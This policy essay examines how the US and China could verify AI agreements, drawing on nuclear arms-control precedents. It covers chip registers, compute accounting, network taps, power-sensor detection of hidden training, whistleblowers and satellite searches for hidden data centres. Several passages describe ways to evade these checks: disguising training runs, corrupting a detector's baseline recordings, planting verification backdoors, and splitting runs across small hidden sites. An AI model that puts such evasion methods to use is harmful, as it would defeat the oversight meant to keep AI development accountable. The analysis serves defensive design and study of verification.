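The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 added inspectors to check what each side had declared. In each country, up to 30 foreign monitors lived near one missile plant and checked anything leaving it that was big enough to hold a banned missile. They did not enter the plant. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, especially its technical means. Inspectors confirmed that the declared missiles were gone, but intelligence agencies discovered the later programme.

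New START, which took effect in 2011, limited long-range weapons and allowed 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. It dropped the permanent monitors outside factories, who were reportedly expensive and not very useful. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had ended almost six years before the limits did, for reasons unrelated to missiles. A dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could also stop AI inspections.

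A limited number of visits can deter cheating if inspectors choose sites at random. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and hides a forbidden project across ten of them. Ten random visits have a 67 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, and 20 visits have a 90 percent chance, which is the detection probability the IAEA sets as its standard for the most sensitive nuclear material. If the project fits into a single data centre, 20 visits have only a 20 percent chance of reaching it.

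These figures are based on the assumption that an inspector who reaches the right building will recognise the violation. That was fair for missiles, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The monitors outside the missile plants may be the better model. A team at the gate of a data centre could count chips going in and out without seeing the work inside, though it could not stop anyone from sending model weights out over a cable.

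AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the opposite approach, reciprocal inspections of whole laboratories, which it argues could enforce detailed limits on AI development. Inspectors would find much more by examining an entire research operation than by walking through a server hall, but they would also see unpublished research. Governments rejected much milder inspections for most of the Cold War. Even companies under the same government find it hard to agree to check each other. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude it.

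### A neutral inspector

A state could give a neutral inspector more access than it would give a rival, because the neutral inspector has less use for what it learns. The Korean armistice of July 1953 created a commission of four neutral states to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or better weapons. The United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Because each side had picked two friendly states, the commission reproduced the original dispute. The two pairs often disagreed, and the UN Command complained that the North was obstructing the inspection teams. The Command expelled the teams from the South in 1956, and inspections ended.

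A narrower arrangement worked in the Sinai. From 1976 to 1980, American civilians ran sensors around two mountain passes and reported movements to both Egypt and Israel. The Americans only had to detect people and vehicles entering a small area, and both governments wanted the Americans there.

Private experts have sometimes gained access before government experts did. In July 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Neither government had yet admitted the other's official experts to a test site. The scientists could show that monitoring was possible, but they had no authority to declare a violation.

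For AI, a small state such as Switzerland or Singapore might be acceptable to both powers. It would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work in the two countries under inspection. Its inspectors would learn secrets from both countries, so each country's intelligence services would have a strong reason to recruit them. The job would be easier to fill if it were as narrow as the one in the Sinai, such as repeating one agreed test on a model in the developer's building.

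### Testing at home and accepting the result

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". It is close to the fourth option, in which each country's institute tests its own companies' models. Foreigners don't need to enter a laboratory, and the other government learns only what the institute reports.

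The nearest nuclear precedent is the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, which had no verification system of its own. Inspections under an older treaty, START I, filled part of the gap for several years. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once those inspections ended, but they still expected Russia to comply because a large arsenal was expensive to keep. Accepting a rival's word is reasonable when the rule requires something the rival would do anyway. A promise to test models for dangerous capabilities might meet this condition, since many companies already do so, but a promise to hold back a profitable model that fails the tests does not.

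The institutes would also have to be credible, and neither country is well prepared. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 column, that the American testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), has 15 million dollars a year, while its British counterpart has almost 90 million. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable American models released in 2025 and one British model. China has no such centre and divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. A foreign government would struggle to tell an honest but understaffed institute from one ordered not to look for problems.

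Joint testing would help. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024, but their countries are allies. American and Chinese testers could start with an open-weight model.

### Devices that report to both

Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own, and any member could obtain the pictures. Both sides therefore knew in advance how much detail the cameras could capture, and had access to the same evidence afterwards. The flights began in 2002 and continued through years of bad relations, until the United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

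A comparable device for AI would report only an agreed fact about the chips or the model, so it could reveal less than any human visitor. In the approach Lawfare describes, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the right code ran on the right data. Dong likewise argues that the developer need not be the only one to hold tamper-evident records.

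The device is hard to trust because the host fears that it transmits more than the agreed fact, and the other side fears that the host has altered it. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. They built working prototypes, but the two countries never used them for inspections. A device for AI would be more complicated and would need frequent updates, and both sides would have to examine it again with each update.

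### Matching the arrangement to the rule

The rule on weapons testing requires evidence for several claims, and the five arrangements differ in which claims they can support. The table gives an assessment for three of these claims.

| Arrangement | The company declared every large model | The model passed the agreed test | The model on sale is the one tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Partly, by finding undeclared sites | No, unless an informant reports it | No |
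| Inspecting each other | Only for the sites that inspectors visit | Partly, from records and interviews | Only with a confidential way to compare models |
| A neutral inspector | Only for the sites that it visits | Yes, if it can repeat the test | Yes, if it may examine the weights |
| Testing at home | On the host's word | Yes, if the institute is honest | On the host's word |
| Devices that report to both | Only for chips that have a device | Partly, because a device cannot supervise a trial with human subjects | Yes, if the device works |

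No arrangement in the table covers all three claims. Coverage is weakest in the first column, since four of the arrangements depend on knowing where to look. Any combination therefore has to include outside observation, even though it is useless for the other two claims. For the second claim, testing at home is the quickest to start because it needs no new equipment, and the other arrangements could later replace the host's word with evidence.

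Nuclear verification grew in a similar way. Baker finds that all the strongest systems replaced weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake. He recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that states can extend quickly. But the early nuclear systems had decades to improve, and frontier AI may not allow that much time.

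### What the IAEA can do that rivals cannot

The IAEA also depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker considers irreplaceable, but its inspections add credibility. If the United States publishes a satellite photograph and accuses another country, other governments may suspect a forgery or a political motive. Many of them will believe IAEA inspectors who visit the site and find uranium particles.

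Under its strongest agreements, the agency can request access to almost any location on 24 hours' notice. If it cannot establish that a state is complying, it can report that to the UN Security Council without proving that the state is building a weapon. Two rivals that inspect each other can also agree to short notice, but they have no third party to report to, so each accusation remains one government's word against the other's.

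A common inspectorate has weaknesses too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce its findings, and expects any "IAEA for AI" to have the same limits. A common inspectorate can also be slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activity existed in 60 of the 132 states under its strongest agreements. Requiring consensus can delay decisions further, as *Governing dual-use technologies* observes of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. Two governments acting alone could at least change a procedure without persuading dozens of others.

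The IAEA's verification budget was about 150 million dollars in 2022, ten times what the American testing centre for AI receives. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear material. Verifiers in both fields must protect secrets, cover private companies as well as governments, and expect a skilled opponent. But AI is harder to verify than missiles or uranium in other respects, because a model, unlike a missile, is easy to copy and hard to measure. AI was also a low security priority when Baker wrote in 2023, so states were less willing to pay for intrusive checks. The events of 2026 have made it a higher priority, but neither government has yet offered to admit an inspector.

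### What Americans and Chinese have already checked

American and Chinese officials have checked sensitive matters in each other's countries, though the two states have never had a treaty with inspections like those of the INF Treaty. The clearest case is the inspection of auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, which Beijing refused to let American regulators carry out for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Under a 2020 US law, those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. The two governments signed an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining the work of two audit firms. In December the American regulator announced that it had received complete access.

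Secrecy had seemed an absolute objection until refusing access became expensive. The inspectors also worked in Hong Kong, away from the companies' own offices, and could view some sensitive information without taking copies. Both arrangements might suit AI test records. However, only one side had access to the other's records, and those records concerned money rather than national defence.

American officials can also visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said. Chinese officials accompany them under an understanding from 2004. Cooperation improved after Washington announced in October 2022 that it would restrict exports to companies it could not check. These visits are similar to counting chips, but they again depended on American control over something China wanted, and China's leverage in AI is different.

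A less encouraging case is the work that scientists at American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began in 1995 on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. They held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998, but the programme ended after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. Although the work concerned safety, the people and institutions doing it also held the weapons secrets.

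Most American and Chinese work on AI safety has been unofficial. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run talks on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the talks helped prepare the government meeting in Geneva in 2024. The participants had met 14 times by June 2026, according to the Chinese edition of a Tsinghua report. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for security studies, notes that each side had published three reports on AI terminology. Agreed definitions help in writing rules, but after seven years the talks had not produced a rule that anybody checks.

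### Research before an agreement

Rivals can develop ways of checking before they agree on what to limit. The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it. American officials doubted that distant earthquake sensors could measure Soviet explosions accurately, partly because the rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves differently from the rock in Nevada. They preferred to measure how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, because that speed depends on the size of the explosion.

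The two governments agreed to try both methods on real explosions. Soviet scientists took measurements in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans did so in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side could compare its readings with the other's readings of the same explosion. The governments then negotiated a new protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. They had already agreed to the limit on paper, and the experiment settled a technical dispute that had helped to keep it from taking effect.

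Similar disputes arise over AI, such as whether a device on a chip can report what the chip is doing without leaking secrets. If one country develops the device alone, the other has to search for hidden functions in a finished product. If they develop it together, each can object to a design early, when it is easier to change. Two governments might also be more willing to negotiate a limit once they know what checking it would reveal.

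Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine whether such work is safe to share. They consider four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They then assess four areas of research against these risks:

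- Verification methods carry relatively little risk, because confirming a known fact about a model, such as how much compute went into it, does not improve the model. Work on chip hardware could still expose its weaknesses.
- Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what both sides already know. States may try to shape them to favour their own companies.
- Shared infrastructure is riskier, because a computing cluster for safety research can also train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with it.
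- Evaluations are riskier as well. Testers use special techniques to get the best possible performance from a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own.

This ranking is awkward for the governments because exchanging test methods is among the first steps both have discussed. The exchange would be safer if it began with procedures and testing software and left out the questions about weapons and the techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Bucknall and colleagues judged only the risks and did not try to measure the benefits, so evaluations could still be worth sharing.

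They also identify a risk specific to verification. A partner could hide a flaw, or "verification backdoor", in the joint design and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the system openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Openness also lets researchers in third countries examine the design, which helps if the United States and China do not believe each other's experts.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. They treat their three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary. Oversight includes inspectors and testing institutes, proof includes cryptographic demonstrations that a certain test produced a certain result, and infrastructure includes equipment in data centres. Proof and infrastructure most need joint research, because each side has to trust mathematics, code or hardware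 that it did not develop alone. Oversight needs trained people and legal permission more than new inventions, so governments could begin it while the research continues. Shih and colleagues call for more testing, and for consultation with public authorities and industry, before either country relies on any of these methods.

Such research can also help cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of verification could guide evaders, and that governments could misuse the mechanisms. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed system, and a report on how they succeeded would help anyone planning to do the same. It makes more sense to publish the design and withhold the details of an attack until the researchers have fixed the flaw, as computer security experts often do, than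 to keep everything secret. Under full secrecy, a state with good engineers may find the flaw anyway while honest parties go on trusting the system.

A second objection is that governments can use research as a substitute for agreeing to a limit. Critics of the Reagan administration said this of the Joint Verification Experiment, which they saw as a way to postpone a complete ban on nuclear tests. States did not conclude that ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. In AI, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that joint research grew even as cooperation on policy broke down. This suggests that research can survive bad relations, but governments can also tolerate it for years without acting on the results.

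Others want the official talks to remain modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices and opposes anything resembling arms control negotiations. It also recommends putting senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, after the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled. Such talks could include research on verification but would not make verification mandatory.

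Supporters of scientific exchanges point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several treaties, including the ABM Treaty, and compares them with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. It is hard to know how much Pugwash mattered, because governments also had their own strong reasons to sign. The 1988 experiment had a more direct effect, and its organisers had fixed dates, a specific quantity to measure and a pending treaty that needed the result. A joint AI project could copy this by choosing one claim, such as that the model on sale is the one tested, and giving each side's experts a set time to try to fake it.

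## Checking how AI chips are used, and finding hidden ones

Testing declared models is not enough if a state can train another in secret. Its rival therefore also has to account for how the known chips are used and search for hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four claims that a state has to support:

- The company did its declared work as it said, so a declared model really came from the stated code and data.
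- That work follows the rules, which depends mostly on tests of the model itself.
- The known data centres did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large stock of hidden chips.

If all four claims are true, nobody has used chips on a large scale to break the agreement. But a cheat will look for the claim with the weakest checks. If inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of catching a secret job in a known data centre, but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat will build the hidden one, and the real chance of detection is 30 percent. A cheat could also violate each claim slightly and stay under every limit. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

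### How much an accounting error can hide

Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 145 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025. In a full year it could do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations.

If the verifier's account of that year is off by 2 percent, about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations could go unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Training methods have improved since then, so a secret run of that size would now produce a much stronger model.

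Across twenty such sites, the same 2 percent comes to 5 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for one of the largest runs. Whether a state could exploit all of it depends on the source of the error. If the meters' errors are random, they largely cancel when the verifier adds up the sites, and a state that hid 2 percent at each site would show a steady excess that looks suspicious. But if the verifier underestimates how fast the chips can do the declared work, the error is the same at every site and does not cancel.

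Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. The owner logs what the chips did, the verifier checks the log, and any chip time left over must be too little for a violation. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours. An illustrative account for one month might look like this:

| Use | Declared (million chip-hours) | After checking (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
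| Training a declared model | 50 | 45 |
| Answering users | 17 | 17 |
| Idle time and repairs | 5 | 5 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 5 |

The figures in the owner's declaration add up, but when the verifier repeats a sample of the training on trusted chips, it finds that the job needed only 45 million chip-hours. The other 5 million would be enough for about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. This gap does not prove a violation, since a faulty network could have slowed the real job by a tenth. The verifier would therefore struggle to tell inefficiency from hidden use of the chips.

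Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence for checking how AI chips are used and finding hidden ones. Three are technical: security features in the chip, network taps, and sensors combined with re-running part of the chips' work. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

### Security features inside the chip

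Many chips already have secure boot. When the chip starts, it checks a digital signature on its basic software and blocks any unapproved software. For verification, the approved software could include code that logs the chip's work and signs the log with a secret key. The owner could not later edit or delete an entry without leaving a trace.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such scheme, proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. During training, the chip's built-in software occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights and logs a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the snapshot changes but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors later read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a training record that matches the hashes.

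Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If a secret run used 10,000 of a country's million chips, reading the logs of 300 random chips would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that took part.

This layer gives the clearest view of a chip's work because it records the code and data directly, while the other technical layers infer the work from outside. But the suspect's own chip keeps the record, and current chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Some products have improved, and breaking into an up-to-date iPhone is much harder now than it was ten years ago.

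Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but a flaw in the silicon stays until someone replaces the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The two rivals would also have to trust each other's designers, because Beijing would be relying on logs from chips designed in California and Washington on logs from chips designed by Huawei.

A stronger version would make chips stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed. That would disable even hidden chips once their licences ran out, which no other technical method does. But whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry, and either government seems unlikely to accept that unless it took part in every such decision.

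### Network taps

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap is a separate device on the cable that copies some of this traffic. The verifier can compare a random sample of the copied traffic with what the declared job should have produced. Engineers can add taps to existing data centres. Both sides can examine the tap's design in advance, so the verifier no longer has to rely on data reported by the inspected side's chips.

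A tap works best between individual chips, where most of the traffic is. The hardware there is proprietary and sometimes shares a package with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it to allow a tap. Taps between whole servers or racks are easier to install but miss much of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the key, and handing over keys weakens the owner's security.

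*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the data centre's outer boundary. A gateway would capture everything that enters or leaves and store a time-stamped hash of it. If questioned later, the owner would have to show that the declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. A secret training run would have to bring in data and send out a model, and neither would fit the declared jobs. The design is still only a schematic, and it would not catch an employee who carried the finished model out on a drive.

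A verifier could also limit traffic without reading any of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Answering text questions needs little outside traffic. A group producing a million words or word fragments a second, at 4 bytes each, needs about 4 megabytes a second. Training one model across many groups needs far more, because a training run involves sending thousands of updates between them. For a model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes, which would take almost six days to send at 4 megabytes a second.

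Developers can shrink this gap by exchanging updates less often and compressing them, and research on distributed training is improving both techniques. The limit would also hinder services that generate video. Still, Scher and Thiergart think it could be built with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need physical access but no code. MIRI would go further and design chips that can run models but not train them. It doubts that today's specialised chips for running models are safe enough, because a determined state might train on them anyway.

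### Power readings and repeated work

Analog sensors measure physical side effects of computing, such as electric current or heat. A chip's power use doesn't directly reveal a company's code, so owners may object less to a power meter than to a network tap. The verifier checks whether declared jobs seem to take too long, whether the chips draw more power than those jobs need, and whether the pattern of readings fits the jobs.

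The sensors cannot show that the declaration is true, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-running part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. An exact match is not always possible, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time.

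The re-running would take place on a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply the machines so that the owner cannot rig them. To keep the verifier from taking the model, the owner would control what leaves the room. The main technical gap is that a dishonest developer may be able to fake saved copies that pass the test without doing the training. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect such fakes but have no complete solution.

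The sensors have made the most visible progress in 2026. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current of an Nvidia H200 and used software to distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for types of model that were new to the software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that the chips already produce and reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip.

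Both teams also tried to evade their own systems. The hardest workload to detect was light fine-tuning mixed with other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, and to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Adding a test that looked for each change to the weights restored Gargiulo and Kulp's rate to at least 98 percent. Light fine-tuning uses little compute, so missing it matters less for a limit on large training runs than for a rule against removing a model's safeguards.

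Kimpson's system learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, whereas earlier systems learned what training looks like. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of work, including training disguised in five ways. The system flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training. On the test day, it also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers to users, typically within three seconds.

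These results come from one chip running a model far smaller than frontier models. Kimpson did not test the diluted fine-tuning that had fooled the earlier systems, or a cheat who tailored the disguise to the detector. The system also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, most of it idle time. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would raise over 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for patterns, such as thousands of chips raising an alarm together.

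A more serious weakness is that the owner can corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the system learns from. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half-hour recording that set the alarm level. The system then missed the hardest disguised run completely, and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors. It still caught undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. Inspectors therefore have to watch the recordings being made, and later test the system with disguised training of their own.

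Training repeats the same step many times, which gives a whole building's power use a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show how a meter outside the computers could detect that rhythm, although they tested the idea only on simulated power readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers examine how much hidden computing could occur at a given power reading. Kimpson reports that this upper limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared work, which supports RAND's pairing of sensors with re-running.

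Engineers have also begun to build whole systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by the hardware company Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo, which also hosted the chip in Kimpson's test, is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its findings should be more credible than a developer's own. Both companies have an interest in the article, which gives no results from either pilot.

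Even a working design would take time to install. To keep the error small, a verifier might need millions of sensors or taps, one for every chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. To guard against hidden functions, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs with no internet connection, and dismantling a random sample to check that nobody has added anything.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

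Large secret projects need many people, and any of them may reveal the project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These contributor lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

In a whistleblower programme, verifiers would show employees some of their company's declarations and ask whether they were true. Verifiers would meet staff regularly in person, because an anonymous hotline is little use to employees whose government monitors their phone calls. They could offer rewards, and would ask only about matters the agreement covers so that staff did not reveal unrelated secrets. Verifiers would also interview employees who had not come forward, asking them similar questions and looking for contradictions between their answers.

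These methods need no new equipment, so states could use them at short notice. How well they work depends on the size and loyalty of the secret team. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 50 would then have a 64 percent chance of being exposed within the year, and a team of ten would have an 18 percent chance. In a real project the chances would not be independent, since a government would pick people it trusted and watch them closely. An employee who tells a foreign inspector about a secret state programme may also face prosecution for espionage, whatever protection the agreement offers.

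AI may weaken these layers. If AI systems take over much of the engineering, fewer people will know what a company is training, though some staff would probably remain, such as managers and the technicians who maintain the buildings.

A state can gather intelligence without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has long relied on intelligence from states. Outside sources can help too. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, although people still dispute where the group got its information. But intelligence is hard to share without exposing how a state obtained it, so a government may be certain of a violation but unable to convince others.

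The human layers also protect the technical ones. Changing a chip's design to defeat its security features would normally require approval from several people at the manufacturer, and tests would show that the chip had changed. To do this secretly, a state would need both those people and the people running the forbidden model to keep quiet.

### Keeping a register of chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A training run can be spread over many buildings, but the chips come from a few factories. Every AI chip would be listed in a register from the day it left the factory. The owner would record each sale or move, and keep proof when a chip broke or was scrapped.

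The simplest check is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to see whether any leave. They could do this with existing equipment. They would not have to count every chip, because a random sample from the register would show whether many were missing. If 5,000 of a million registered chips had gone to a secret site, a random sample of 600 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the owner could not produce. The inspectors would have to see the sampled chips before the owner could bring any back. They would also need to allow for innocent losses, since some of the million chips will have broken and disappeared without paperwork.

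Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that whatever answered is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was in Beijing, but not that a chip had moved from a declared site in Shanghai to a hidden one an hour's drive away. A skilled attacker might also extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine.

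The hardest part of setting up the register is recording the chips already in use, because they were sold before any register existed. Of the roughly 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. They expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Nobody has suggested that one owner has them all, but a hidden cluster could contain at most that many chips, ten times as many as the data centre in the example above.

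A register that starts with an honest count becomes more reliable each year, as old chips wear out and new ones are added with full records. The danger is greatest at the start, when states have the least experience with the system.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The table shows how the outward signs fade as sites get smaller. It assumes the same chip speed as before and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling. The descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten, except for the 5,000-chip site, which falls between their size classes.

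| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 3 days | Very large cooling plant and power lines |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 5,000 | 7.5 MW | 58 days | Possibly cooling towers, depending on the design |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 10 months | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
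| 100 | 0.15 MW | 8 years | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They allow only 1 kilowatt per chip, which makes the limit 10,000 chips, but at 1.5 kilowatts it would be about 6,700. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Those four used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the software would find a site with 5,000 chips, which would use 7.5 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find much smaller sites.

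Nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. A government could put the cooling equipment inside a factory that already has cooling towers, or build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state would find it difficult to hide a site as large as 100,000 chips, but they do not rule it out.

Electricity records can also help find hidden chips, because chips use power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after dark. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests sharing these records with verifiers, since the records are less secret than most intelligence, and then visiting any site with unusual consumption. However, cryptocurrency miners and smelters also use power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some of them using hundreds of megawatts.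 A cheating state could also falsify its power companies' records or give the hidden site its own generator.

Satellites and power records are therefore most useful for choosing where to look more closely. Builders and suppliers may leave further traces, since someone has to sell a site with 5,000 chips its transformers, cooling units and fast network equipment. Satellites would not detect a data centre hidden under water, as Baker and colleagues note, but very few companies know how to build one, and each has employees who could reveal it.

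### Scattered, smuggled, home-made and rented chips

A state could divide a forbidden run among many small sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have as much compute as the 100,000-chip data centre, but each would be below the 10-megawatt limit. Together they could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 145 days if they worked together perfectly, or in about 193 days if slow connections between them wasted a quarter of their time.

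A register is better than satellites at detecting hidden chips spread across several sites, because 100,000 chips would be missing from the register whether they were in twenty buildings or one. Spreading them out also requires technicians at every site and fast links between sites, which gives intelligence agencies more to find. Ordinary gaming processors are harder to monitor. Most proposals leave them out, and a violation spread over many thousands of home computers would escape both the register and the technical layers, though it would require a great many accomplices.

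Smuggled chips have factory and sales records, but the records show the wrong owner. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000, which would be more than enough for the twenty sites. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the trade. Even a Chinese company that isn't training models in secret has a reason not to declare smuggled chips, because doing so would expose its suppliers. Negotiators could remove that reason by promising not to punish anyone for chips declared before a fixed date, though the US government might dislike rewarding smugglers.

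Without sales records for chips from China's own factories, American officials could try to estimate production from the number of silicon wafers a factory processes, but the share of chips on each wafer that work is a closely kept secret. If a factory processes 5,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and between 40 and 60 percent of the chips work, it makes between 120,000 and 180,000 working chips a month. Over two months, that gap of 60,000 a month adds up to more than the whole stock needed for the twenty-site scheme. A useful count would need inspectors or cameras where workers test and package the chips, which would also reveal how good the factory is at making them.

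If Chinese chips do less work per watt than American ones, a hidden site that uses them needs more power for the same training run and is easier to find. At half the efficiency, a site matching the 5,000-chip site's compute would need 15 megawatts, which is above the level at which satellites have been reliable. Such sites will become harder to find as Chinese chips become more efficient.

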